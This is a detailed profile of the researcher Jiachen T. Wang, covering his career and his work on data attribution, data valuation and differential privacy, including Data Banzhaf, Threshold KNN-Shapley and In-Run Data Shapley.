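# Jiachen T. Wang: career and research on data attribution

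## Education, collaborators, awards and jobs

Jiachen T. Wang is a machine learning researcher who studies how individual training examples affect a model, how to choose training data, and how to keep models from leaking private data. He did his doctoral work at Princeton University under Prateek Mittal, and has written most of his papers with Ruoxi Jia of Virginia Tech. He also goes by Tianhao Wang, the name on his papers until about 2022. Other computer scientists share both names, but the computer science bibliography dblp has an entry that links the name *Jiachen T. Wang* to Princeton.

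### The terms

Wang works on data attribution, which a spam filter can illustrate. Somebody labels ten thousand emails as spam or genuine, and a program adjusts the filter's parameters, the numbers that determine how it classifies emails, until its classifications mostly match the labels. If the finished filter then sends a genuine invoice from a plumber to the junk folder, data attribution means estimating how much each of the ten thousand emails contributed to that mistake. It might turn out that the main cause was thirty genuine invoices that an employee had mislabeled as spam.

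Attribution in this sense is about what shaped the model. It differs from a chatbot linking to a web page that supports its answer, which Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, call corroborative attribution. They also point out that how much an example contributed depends on whether one imagines deleting it, giving it slightly more weight, or swapping the whole mix of data for another. An estimate for one of these changes does not carry over to the others. For deletion, the quantity is f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where f is some measure of the model, θ stands for the parameters that training produced, and θ₋z for those it would have produced without example z. The obvious way to find it is to train again without z. This would be tedious for the spam filter, which would need ten thousand extra training runs, and infeasible for a large language model,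 so much of the research on attribution looks for ways to avoid retraining.

Data valuation uses attribution to score each example or each owner of data. If three companies had pooled their emails to build the filter, they might use the scores to decide how to split the proceeds, or whose emails to use next time. Data curation means choosing what to train on, which includes filtering out bad material, removing duplicates and deciding how much to take from each source. Attribution can inform those choices, but it measures the effect of data already used. Matlin and colleagues note that data that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it.

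During training, the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output on an example gets worse. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise this loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way in many small steps. The filter's builders hold back some of the marked emails, called validation data, to measure how well the filter performs on mail it has never seen. Attribution researchers often score a training example by its effect on validation loss.

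Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. Take two versions of the email collection, D and D′, that differ only in whether one customer's mail is included. A randomised training procedure M meets the basic form of the definition if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the promise. At ε = 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 10.5% likelier because the customer took part, so someone who studies the finished filter learns very little about whether her mail was in the collection. Differential privacy and data attribution therefore concern nearly the same quantity, the effect of a single contribution. Attribution tries to measure it, and differential privacy caps it.

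### What he set out to do

In his late 2025 CV, Wang says he aims to develop methods for data attribution, curation and privacy that have a theoretical basis and still work at the scale of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products. His reason is that bad decisions about data affect everything built afterwards, leading to unreliable predictions from opaque models, computing power wasted on poor data, and leaks of private information.

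He made a similar case in a talk at the University of Chicago on 25 February 2025. According to the abstract, UChicago CS's *Fueling Responsible AI with Data Attribution* (2025), knowing how training data shapes a model's behaviour should help with choosing data, and also with privacy, safety and copyright. Wang first presented a game-theoretic framework for learning algorithms that involve randomness (probably Data Banzhaf, his 2023 scoring method, though the abstract does not name it), then discussed how to do attribution efficiently for large language models.

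This is a broad programme for one doctoral student, and he did not begin with attribution.

### From Waterloo to Princeton

Wang studied computer science and statistics at the University of Waterloo in Canada from September 2016 to May 2019. From June 2018 until the end of his degree, he was also a research assistant to Florian Kerschbaum, who supervised his work on machine learning security. The two later published a method for watermarking neural networks, which hides a mark in a model's parameters so that the owner can prove where a copy came from.

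He then took a master's degree in computational science and engineering at Harvard, from September 2019 to May 2021. He wrote his thesis on how privacy losses add up when someone queries several private systems at once. His thesis adviser was Salil Vadhan, who works on the theory of differential privacy. Wang stayed on as Vadhan's research assistant until August 2021. In the autumn of 2020, he helped teach a Harvard course on fairness and privacy for Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy.

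Wang's first recorded work on data valuation for machine learning came between his two years at Harvard, when he was a remote visiting student at the University of California, Berkeley, from May to August 2020. His mentors were Dawn Song, a professor known for her work on computer security, and Ruoxi Jia. That year, the three of them and two other co-authors published a book chapter on valuing data in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their raw data.

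Jia has been his most consistent collaborator. According to *Enabling Responsible Data Science*, Virginia Tech's profile of her, she finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, stayed as a postdoctoral fellow until 2020, and then became an assistant professor at Virginia Tech. Her doctoral research used sensor data from buildings to run lighting and air conditioning more efficiently. She worried that the same sensors could seriously threaten privacy, and she moved towards "responsible data science". Wang spent the summer of 2021 as her research assistant at Virginia Tech, working on privacy-preserving machine learning and on methods that improve a model by improving its data.

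Wang began working with Jia before his doctorate. By the time he reached Princeton, they had written the book chapter, a paper on defending against attacks that reconstruct training data from a model, and another on making differentially private training more accurate. His position in Jia's group at Virginia Tech was a summer job, not part of a degree. From September 2021, his doctoral advisor was Mittal, in Princeton's department of electrical and computer engineering.

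Mittal works on the security and privacy of the internet and AI systems. The Blavatnik Awards' *Prateek Mittal* page lists him as a 2025 national finalist and credits him with work behind more than 2.5 billion of the cryptographic certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Mittal had done his own postdoctoral research at Berkeley under Song, Wang's former host, so the two already knew each other's work well when Mittal became Wang's advisor.

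Wang's CV lists 18 published papers that he says he led or contributed to significantly. Jia is a co-author on 15 of them, Mittal on eight and Song on five. All four co-wrote three papers, published between late 2024 and spring 2025, on scoring or selecting data for large models. The three papers without Jia are all about privacy. Judging by this list, Wang's collaboration with Jia was probably more important to his research on valuation than his work with his doctoral advisor.

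### Microsoft and Google

Wang has held two research positions in industry, both while he was a doctoral student. From June to August 2024 he was an intern at Microsoft Research in New York, where Huseyin Inan, Janardhan Kulkarni and Ida Momennejad mentored him on continual pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Continual pretraining means training an existing model further in this way on new text. At the end of the internship he gave a talk to the laboratory's reading group on a method of continual pretraining that preserves influence, so he seems to have brought his interest in attribution to the internship.

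In March 2025 he became a student researcher at Google Research, again remotely. He describes the subject as "Gemini Data", after Google's family of large models, and names Lin Chen, Mohammad Hossein Bateni and Vahab Mirrokni as his mentors. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which Wang wrote with Mittal, Jia, Song and three others, thanks the three mentors and two of their Google colleagues for comments on an early version. Wang had already spoken twice at Google's privacy seminar, in May 2023 about measuring privacy loss and in January 2024 about a privacy-friendly way to value data.

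### Awards and conference work

Wang's best-known award is for *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, which presents a way to score training data during a single training run. Machine learning conferences fill much of the role that journals fill in other sciences, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest. ICLR (2025) named three outstanding papers and gave honorable mentions to three others, including this one, which Wang wrote with Mittal, Song and Jia. A committee of nine began with 36 papers that had exceptional review scores or a recommendation from the conference's area chairs. Every member read the finalists and ranked them on criteria such as theoretical insight and experimental rigour. Mittal also co-wrote one of the three outstanding papers, on why the safety training of language models is easy to undo.

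Wang describes the award in his CV as a "Best Paper Honorable Mention" and as one of six papers recognised among more than 11,000 submissions. Both descriptions are accurate. ICLR (2025) also used the words "Best Paper" for the prize in its press release of 23 April 2025. The six papers include the three that won the prize.

In 2025 he also became an Apple Scholar in AI and machine learning. Apple (2025) chose 21 doctoral students from around the world, each nominated by their university, and listed Wang under "Data-Centric AI". The fellowship pays for doctoral study and includes a mentor at Apple and the chance of an internship. Wang says it covers him from 2025 to 2027.

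The year before, he took part in Rising Stars in Data Science, a workshop that UC San Diego hosted with the University of Chicago and Stanford on 14 and 15 November 2024. The workshop is for postdocs and doctoral students within a year of finishing, and consists mostly of research talks and advice on finding an academic or industry job. It selected thirty people, according to the University of Chicago's *2024 rising stars* page.

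Wang's CV lists his Princeton awards. He received the Gordon Y. S. Wu Fellowship when he arrived in 2021 and, in May 2023, an early career award given to two second-year doctoral students in the department. The Yan Huo *94 Graduate Fellowship, which had three recipients in the department, supported him in the spring of 2025.

He also reports nine oral or spotlight presentations, which conferences give to between about 1.5% and 3% of submissions, by his figures. His publication list matches this count, with five orals and four spotlights. Eight of the nine papers are about valuing, attributing or selecting data, and only one is purely about privacy, the field of his master's thesis.

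In December 2024, at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, he gave a two-hour tutorial with Jia and Ludwig Schmidt on selecting data for foundation models. Its subtitle, "From Heuristics to Principled Methods", roughly sums up what he thinks the field needs. At ICLR 2025 he was lead organiser of a workshop on data problems for foundation models, with Jia and Song among the six other organisers. In September 2025 he and Jia were among the many researchers who co-wrote *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of the field.

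### Position in 2026

On his homepage in January 2026, Wang described himself as a student researcher at Google and a final-year doctoral candidate at Princeton who was on the job market. According to his CV, the Google position was due to end in May 2026.

The latest dated evidence of where Wang works is *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 20 May 2026), which examines the errors of methods including one of his and lists him as a co-author at Princeton. This is good evidence that he was at Princeton when he did the work, but weaker evidence that he was still there on that date, since researchers often keep an old affiliation on a paper they finish after moving. No thesis, defence notice or announcement of a faculty post had come to light by early December 2026. He may well have graduated since May or gone into industry, but his last recorded position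 is doctoral candidate at Princeton.

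## Early research on privacy and on valuing data in small models

### Interleaved questions to private systems

Wang's Harvard thesis addressed a problem that came out of OpenDP, an open-source project that builds software for differential privacy. Suppose a hospital and an insurer each let outsiders query their records through a differentially private system, and some people appear in both sets of records. An analyst can query the hospital, use the answer to choose a question for the insurer, then go back to the hospital with a more specific question. Each system limits what its own answers reveal about any one person, but nobody had worked out whether interleaving the questions could reveal more than finishing with one system before starting on the next. The risk was plausible because cryptographers already knew that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing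 anything else, can lose that property when several run at once.

Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, answered the question for pure differential privacy, the basic form with ε as its only parameter. Take two versions of the hospital's records, one with a certain patient and one without, and let a single bit record which version is real. Vadhan and Wang proved that a machine that receives only a noisy copy of this bit can produce answers with exactly the same probabilities as the system's. The copy is correct with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which at ε = 0.1 is about 52.5%, slightly better than a coin toss. The hard part was showing that one machine works for every possible line of questioning, since the analyst may change her plan halfway through. It follows that, whatever order she asks her questions in, she can learn no more from k systems about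 whether the patient took part than she could from k noisy bits, and researchers already had an exact formula for the privacy loss from those bits.

The proof did not cover approximate differential privacy, which adds a tiny allowance δ to the right-hand side of the definition. For this case, Vadhan and Wang used a cruder argument, switching one system at a time from one version of the data to the other and adding up the changes. Their bound for k systems gives a total ε of kε and a total δ of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ten systems with ε = 0.1, the total δ is about 16.3δ, compared with 10δ under the simplest rule for one-shot releases. They also could not carry over the better rules, under which ε grows only with the square root of k. They suspected from computer experiments that these rules did hold, but left the question open.

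Two papers independently proved the approximate case in July 2022. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, extended the noisy-bit method to it and used a different technique for Rényi differential privacy, another common variant. Vadhan and Zhang (2022), in *Concurrent Composition Theorems for Differential Privacy*, proved a more general theorem that includes it. So k analysts who each have a privacy allowance can learn no more by coordinating their questions than the ordinary rules for k releases already permit. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, then allowed the analyst to start new systems and choose their privacy parameters along the way, and supplied working code. Wang was not an author of these follow-up papers, and by then much of his work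 was on data valuation.

### The Shapley value and noisy training

Most of that work starts from the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gain among its members. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, and separately Jia and colleagues, applied it to training data. Let N be a training set of n examples, and let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S, usually its accuracy on validation data. The Shapley value of example i is

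φᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ [1 / C(n−1, k−1)] · Σ_S [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where k runs from 1 to n, the inner sum covers every subset S of k − 1 other examples, and C(n−1, k−1) is the number of such subsets. In words, take all groups of a given size, find the average improvement from adding i to them, and then average the results over all sizes.

It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Dummy player: an example that adds the same amount c to every subset has value c.
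- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset have equal values.
- Linearity: if one adds two performance measures together, the values add up too.
- Efficiency: the values of all the examples sum to U(N), the performance of the model trained on everything.

The trouble is the cost. A training set of just 20 examples has more than a million subsets, and each one needs its own trained model. In practice researchers train on a random sample of subsets and estimate the rest, which still means a great deal of retraining. (Wang later got rid of the retraining with In-Run Data Shapley.)

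Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, also found that randomness in training can make data rankings unreliable. Neural networks learn from small random batches of data, so two runs on the same examples produce models with slightly different accuracy. Wang and Jia computed Data Shapley scores five times for images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the random seed for training. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.038. For leave-one-out, which scores an example by the drop in performance when it is removed from the full set, the average was about 0.001. A user who threw out the lowest-ranked images would have thrown out mostly different images each time.

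The formula helps to explain this. Shapley gives the few subsets of nearly full size as much total weight as the many mid-sized ones. With 20 examples, the single comparison that adds i to all 19 others has a weight of 1/20, while each comparison that adds i to ten others has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million. One lucky training run on a nearly full set can therefore move an example a long way up the ranking.

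Wang and Jia's remedy was the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1964. It weights every subset equally:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ_S [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

with S now running over all subsets of the other examples. This keeps the first three axioms and gives up efficiency. Suppose a training set consists of three identical examples, any one of which yields the full gain of 0.9. Under Shapley, an example adds 0.9 to the empty set and nothing to a set of one or two, so its value is (0.9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.3. Under Banzhaf there are four subsets of the other two examples, and only the empty one leaves anything to gain, so the value is 0.9/4 = 0.225. The Shapley values sum to 0.9 and the Banzhaf values to 0.675.

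The missing 0.225 doesn't matter if the scores are used only to rank examples, which is the use Wang and Jia mainly had in mind, but it is a problem for anyone using them to divide money. Scaling the scores so that they add up to the total would break one of the other axioms, because only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

In return, Banzhaf rankings are less sensitive to noise in the performance scores. Wang and Jia defined a rule's safety margin as the smallest disturbance to the scores that could reverse the order of some pair of examples, counting only pairs whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every subset size. They measured the disturbance as the square root of the summed squares of the errors over all subsets. Among all rules that satisfy the first three axioms, Banzhaf has the largest margin, τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) for n examples. For 20 examples, their formulas give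 512τ for Banzhaf, about 13τ for Shapley and τ for leave-one-out. These are worst-case figures, and random training noise will rarely alter the scores in the most damaging way. Still, in the CIFAR-10 test, Banzhaf rankings from different runs had a correlation of about 0.856.

Equal weighting also means that estimating the scores takes less computation. To score example i, one trains models on random subsets of the data and subtracts the average performance of the models trained without i from the average of those trained with it. The same models can be used to score every example, and Wang and Jia proved that no other rule in the family allows this shortcut.

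A stable ranking can still be a poor one, and Wang and Jia's evidence that Banzhaf scores are useful is mixed. They used the scores to decide how often each example should appear in training, and Banzhaf gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 datasets. The margins were often small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf, 63.5% with Shapley and 60.9% with no weighting. They also flipped 10% of the labels and checked whether the mislabeled examples scored in the bottom tenth. They claim the best overall performance for Banzhaf on this task, which seems generous. It came first on six of the 13 datasets, and the F1 scores in their table, a standard measure of detection, average about 0.33 for Banzhaf and 0.35 for Shapley. Banzhaf beat Shapley on all four of the larger datasets, but it scored only about 0.2 on them, compared with 0.1 for flagging examples at random.

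Others have since tested how the rankings respond when the user changes the performance measure. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), Banzhaf rankings were the most stable overall. Their advantage was clear on data about the Titanic's passengers, but on some data all the rules did about equally well. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) is less favourable. Under some changes, Banzhaf rankings shifted about as much as Shapley rankings did, and for 2% to 5% of examples the choice of measure decided whether a filter that drops the bottom tenth would remove them. The safety margin does not help much here because it concerns errors in measuring performance, not disagreement about what to measure.

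### Nearest neighbours and leaky scores

Exact Shapley values take little computation for a K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier, which has no training stage and labels a new item by looking at the K stored examples most similar to it. Jia and colleagues showed in 2019 that sorting the examples by their distance from a validation item allows all the Shapley values to be calculated with a short recursive formula. For images or text, users first convert each item into a list of numbers with an existing neural network. Wang and Jia refined the method, called KNN-Shapley, in a technical note of April 2023. According to Wang's CV, an EU-funded project for trading data adopted the note in its technical design.

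Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Threshold KNN-Shapley* that telling people what their data is worth, as a trading platform presumably would, can reveal whether someone else's record is in the dataset. Suppose a platform values medical records, and a man wants to know whether it holds his neighbour's. He submits a copy of the record and asks for its value. If the original is already there, the two copies share the credit, so the value is lower. To judge what counts as low, he computes values on his own datasets, with and without the record. Wang and colleagues tested this attack on nine datasets, with 200 members and 200 non-members each. They report AUROC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Results ranged from about 0.50 to 0.77, depending on the dataset and K. The leak is modest, but they built the attack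 only as a proof of concept and did not try to optimise it.

The standard defence is to add noise in proportion to the most that any one person's data could change the result. With KNN-Shapley, that much noise makes the scores useless. In a two-class problem, one person's data can change another's score for a single validation item by at least 0.25, while most scores are around 1/N for N training examples, or 0.0001 when N is 10,000.

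Wang and colleagues instead changed the classifier to use every stored example within a fixed distance of the new item. An example's Shapley value then depends on only three counts of the other examples: the total, the number within that distance, and the number of those with the right label. One person can change each count by at most one, so a little noise is enough to make the counts private, and the scores computed from them are then private too. Because every score uses the same noisy counts, data owners who compare their scores learn nothing extra about anyone else. The method also needs no sorting, so its running time grows in proportion to N rather than N log N. In practice, it was about 30% faster on large datasets.

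To test the private version, they flipped 10% of the labels and measured how well low scores identified the mislabeled examples. The table gives the AUROC at ε = 0.1, a strict privacy setting, for the three datasets they report in most detail.

| Dataset | Threshold KNN-Shapley | KNN-Shapley with noise | KNN-Shapley with noise and subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 0.883 | 0.490 | 0.733 |
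| Phoneme | 0.816 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| CPU | 0.932 | 0.490 | 0.881 |

Subsampling, which computes scores from a random part of the data, restored some of the older method's accuracy but made it about 30 times slower. The private version of the new method reduced the membership attack's performance to roughly the level of guessing.

The change reduced accuracy only slightly when privacy was not needed. Without noise, the threshold method did slightly better than KNN-Shapley on five of 13 datasets and slightly worse on eight, with a largest loss of 0.057. Retraining-based Data Shapley scored between 0.47 and 0.55, about chance level, on the nine datasets where running it was feasible. Wang and his coauthors attribute these scores to the small number of subsets that can be sampled and the randomness of training.

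The guarantee has limits. It assumes an honest central server that sees everyone's data, and it does not protect the validation data. It also covers telling each owner their own score, which is weaker than publishing the whole list. If the scores determine payments, the added noise makes the payments partly random as well. Even so, the method is still unusual. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, compared twelve approaches to valuation, including Data Banzhaf, and the threshold method was the only one with a proven limit on how far one record can move the scores. (The Wang on that paper is a different Tianhao Wang, at the University of Virginia.)

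### When Data Shapley selects badly

By 2024 many researchers were using Data Shapley to choose training data by keeping the examples with the highest scores. Some reported large improvements over random selection, while others reported none. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why the results varied. The co-authors included Zou, who had helped propose Data Shapley.

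Wang and colleagues began with an impossibility result about someone who sees only the Shapley values and must say which of two datasets would train the better model. She has one worst-case probability of being right when the first dataset is at least as good, and another when it is worse. They proved that the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total she would get by tossing a coin. A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, but only n Shapley values, so very different patterns of performance can produce the same values.

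In their example, three hospitals supply data for a model that must handle three equally common types of case. In one scenario, each hospital covers a different type, so any two together give an accuracy of 2/3. In another, hospitals 1 and 2 both cover the same two types and hospital 3 covers the remaining one. Hospitals 1 and 2 together still give 2/3, but 1 and 3 together give perfect accuracy. Every hospital has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios, so a buyer who can afford two datasets cannot tell from these values whether it matters which two she picks. The theorem also applies to leave-one-out and to Data Banzhaf, Wang's own earlier method.

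The result covers every conceivable performance function, however strange, and Wang and colleagues went on to look for functions on which Data Shapley does work. One case is a dataset that mixes good and bad examples. If replacing a bad example with a good one never hurts, whatever else is in the training set, then the good examples all rank at the top. More generally, they proved that Data Shapley picks the best subset of every size when performance has the form

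v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ),

where the sum runs over the examples in S, each with a fixed weight wᵢ, and f is an increasing function. They call these monotonically transformed modular functions. What they rule out is redundancy, because an example's weight stays the same whatever the company it keeps. Take the three identical examples from before, worth 0.3 each, and add a fourth that always contributes 0.1. Anyone choosing two examples by score would take two of the copies and get 0.9, when one copy and the fourth example would give 1.0.

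The experiments fit this account. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on several datasets, estimated Data Shapley from 40,000 subset evaluations, and compared the subsets it selected with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, its subsets did slightly better than the average random subset or worse, and they did far worse than the best one. After the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, its subsets came close to the best random subset or beat it. The selections were judged on the same validation data used to compute the scores, which if anything should have favored Data Shapley, so its failure on clean data is fairly convincing.

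They also proposed a check to run before relying on the scores. It fits a function of the form above to the subset performances already collected and measures the error. In tests on 200 versions of each dataset, with 0 to 50% of labels flipped, Data Shapley made good selections when the fit was close, but sometimes did well and sometimes badly when the fit was poor. The check is less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

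Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept that ranking by Data Shapley can select data poorly, but argue that the impossibility result need not apply to performance functions that come from real models and data. They attribute the failures to redundancy, because the top scores can all go to near-duplicates or to examples of a single class. Their method computes separate Shapley values for each validation example, where a given training example nearly always either helps or hurts. Averaging these values would reproduce ordinary Data Shapley, because of the linearity axiom. So they combine them with a function that gives less and less credit for helping with validation examples the chosen data already handles, and add training examples one at a time. They report substantially better selections for little extra computing time once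 the Shapley values have been computed.

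## Measuring each example's influence within one training run

Nobody can retrain a model on thousands of subsets when a single training run takes weeks. Retraining-based Data Shapley also averages over many models that nobody will use, while people usually want to know about one particular model. A company that has just released a chatbot, for example, presumably wants to know which data shaped that chatbot. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), the paper that earned the ICLR honorable mention, proposed In-Run Data Shapley, which scores every example while the model trains once.

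### Scoring one update at a time

At step t of training, the program takes a small batch of examples and moves the parameters from θₜ to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z),

where the sum runs over the batch, ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Wang and colleagues treat each step as a separate game, with the examples in the batch as players. For any subset S of the batch, they imagine taking the step with only the examples in S. The payoff is the decrease in loss on a validation example v:

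Uₜ(S) = ℓ(θₜ, v) − ℓ(θₜ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), v),

with the sum now running over S. (Their own formula subtracts the other way round, which would give helpful examples scores below zero, yet they describe harmful data as "negative". Counting a decrease as positive removes the clash.)

An example's total score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps that used it. The linearity axiom allows this addition, and the efficiency axiom ensures that the scores of all the examples add up to the total drop in validation loss over the run.

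A batch of 16 examples still has 65,536 subsets, far too many to try at every step. Wang and colleagues get around this with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a known point from its slope there and, for more accuracy, its curvature. One training step changes the parameters very little, so the estimate is usually close. If one uses the slope alone, each example lowers the validation loss by the same amount whichever others are present, and that amount is therefore its Shapley value:

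φₜ(z) = η · ∇ℓ(θₜ, v) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z).

The two gradients form a dot product, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. It is positive when a step that helps with z also helps with v. Including curvature gives the second-order value

φₜ(z) = η · ∇ℓ(θₜ, v) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) − (η²/2) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)ᵀ H Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, zⱼ),

where the Hessian H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the validation loss, and the sum covers the whole batch. The extra term typically lowers an example's score when the batch contains others like it, so near-duplicates share the credit.

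For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and a validation gradient of (1, 0). The batch holds example A, with gradient (2, 1), and example B, with gradient (−1, 1). Their first-order values are 0.2 and −0.1. If H is the identity matrix, the loss curves equally in every direction. The gradients sum to (1, 2), so the correction is 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 for A and 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 for B. Subtracting it gives second-order values of 0.18 and −0.105, which sum to 0.075, exactly the amount by which the full step lowers the loss. The Shapley formula gives the same value for A, because A alone would lower the loss by 0.175 and adding A to B improves the result by 0.185, for an average of 0.18.

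At this level of approximation, the Shapley and Banzhaf values, which Wang compared in earlier work, are equal. This is because the expansion contains no interactions among more than two examples, and both rules split a two-way interaction equally.

Garima Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed the first-order score in 2020, under the name TracIn-Ideal, but considered it infeasible to compute. Their practical version used only a few saved copies of the model and only its last layer. Wang and colleagues justified the score using game theory and, more importantly, found an efficient way to compute it at every training step and for every layer.

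### The ghost dot-product

The difficulty is that ordinary training computes one total gradient for the batch, not a separate gradient for each example. It does this in a single backward pass through the network, which is much faster than running a pass for each example.

Wang and colleagues noticed that they needed only the dot products, not the gradients themselves. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, an example's gradient is a table containing every entry of one vector, a, times every entry of another, b. Here a is the example's input to the layer, and b is the gradient of its loss with respect to the layer's output. The backward pass produces both anyway. For two examples, the dot product of the full gradients is simply

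(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces two tables of a million numbers each with four lists of a thousand. Text needs extra bookkeeping because each passage has a pair of vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word). The validation example goes through the network together with the batch, so one backward pass produces all the vectors needed. The program then rebuilds the batch's gradient from the stored vectors, leaving out the validation example, and uses that gradient to update the model. Second-order scores need one more backward pass.

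The technique comes from privacy research. Differentially private training usually caps the length of each example's gradient so that no single person's data can change the model much, which requires knowing every length. In 2021 Jaewoo Lee and Daniel Kifer published "ghost clipping", which computes these lengths without forming each example's gradient. A gradient's squared length is its dot product with itself, so Wang and colleagues could adapt the method by replacing one copy of the gradient with the validation gradient. They called the result the "ghost dot-product".

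### Tests on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large public collection of text. On one graphics processor, normal training processed 76.2 examples per second. Computing first-order scores reduced this to 70.5, a slowdown of about 7%, and computing second-order scores reduced it to 34.4. When each example's gradient was computed separately, the rates were 4.2 and 1.8, respectively. By these figures, the ghost technique is about 17 to 19 times faster, although the paper's text gives the speedup as more than 30 times.

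To check the approximation, they took one training step with a batch of 16 and estimated the exact Shapley values by adding the examples in 1,000 random orders. The typical error of the first-order scores was about 0.0003. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the top rate in their training runs, the Spearman correlation between approximate and exact values was 0.99. At 0.005, a rate well above the usual range for pretraining, it fell to 0.79. The published version reports that adding the curvature term did not notably improve accuracy. An earlier draft, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), had put the error in the estimated loss change at under 10% without the term and under 4% with it, but the published version omits those figures.

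The scores were also useful for cleaning data. After 20,000 training steps, about 16% of the text had a negative second-order score, although the Pile's creators had already filtered it. Some of this text was junk, such as strings of meaningless numbers and blank documents. Wang and colleagues removed the text with negative scores and trained a new model, which reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. A larger model, Pythia-410M, also learned faster on cleaned data.

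This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, but the saving is smaller than it sounds. The scoring run was twice as long as the 10,000-step run it sped up, so the method saves computing only if people reuse the cleaned text. The 16% is a share of the roughly 320,000 passages used in those steps, which are a small part of the Pile. Some of the rejected text also looked normal, probably because it differed in subject from the validation data. A negative score means that a passage was unhelpful for a particular validation set at a particular point in training.

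An example's influence depends on when in training the model sees it. For a validation text about mathematics, ordinary web pages helped for the first few steps, then scored below zero, and finally settled near zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to general text teaching basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs to learn only once. Papers from the scientific archive arXiv received a much larger share of the credit than their share of the Pile.

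### Why the order of the data matters

In-Run Data Shapley has two limitations that Wang addressed in a companion paper. It needs the validation data before training starts, and it measures only each example's immediate effect. It scores the examples at each step starting from the parameters that the real run had reached, so the scores don't account for how leaving out an example at step 3, for instance, would have changed training from step 4 onwards.

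Influence functions, the usual way to estimate the effect of a deletion, have a different problem. They use only the final model:

F(z) = ∇ℓ(θ, v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z),

where H is now the Hessian of the total training loss. The derivation assumes that training has settled at a single best solution, which it would have reached whatever the order of the data. Large language models often see each passage only once and stop well before that. An influence function also gives two identical passages the same score even if the model saw one on the first day of training and the other on the last.

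Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead ask what would happen if one removed an example from the step that used it and left every other batch as it was. Satoshi Hara and colleagues had defined this quantity in 2019 and shown that the resulting rise in validation loss is approximately

η · ∇ℓ(θ_T, v)ᵀ · [Π (I − ηₖHₖ)] · ∇ℓ(θₛ, z),

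where s is the step that used z, T marks the end of training, I is the identity matrix, and the product runs over all the steps in between. Each factor shows how one later step alters the example's effect. In a model with one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, every factor is 0.8, so after ten more steps only about 11% of the original effect is left.

Everything in this formula except the validation gradient depends on the training run alone. Wang and colleagues compute that part once for each training example and store it as a vector, the data value embedding. A single dot product between this vector and the gradient of a new test example then gives the training example's influence on that test example.

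They compute the embeddings backwards from the last step. The embedding of an example in the final batch is its gradient times the learning rate. For an earlier example, they start with the same quantity and subtract the embeddings of all later examples, each in proportion to how similar its gradient is to the earlier example's. This method follows from replacing each Hessian with a standard approximation built from the gradients.

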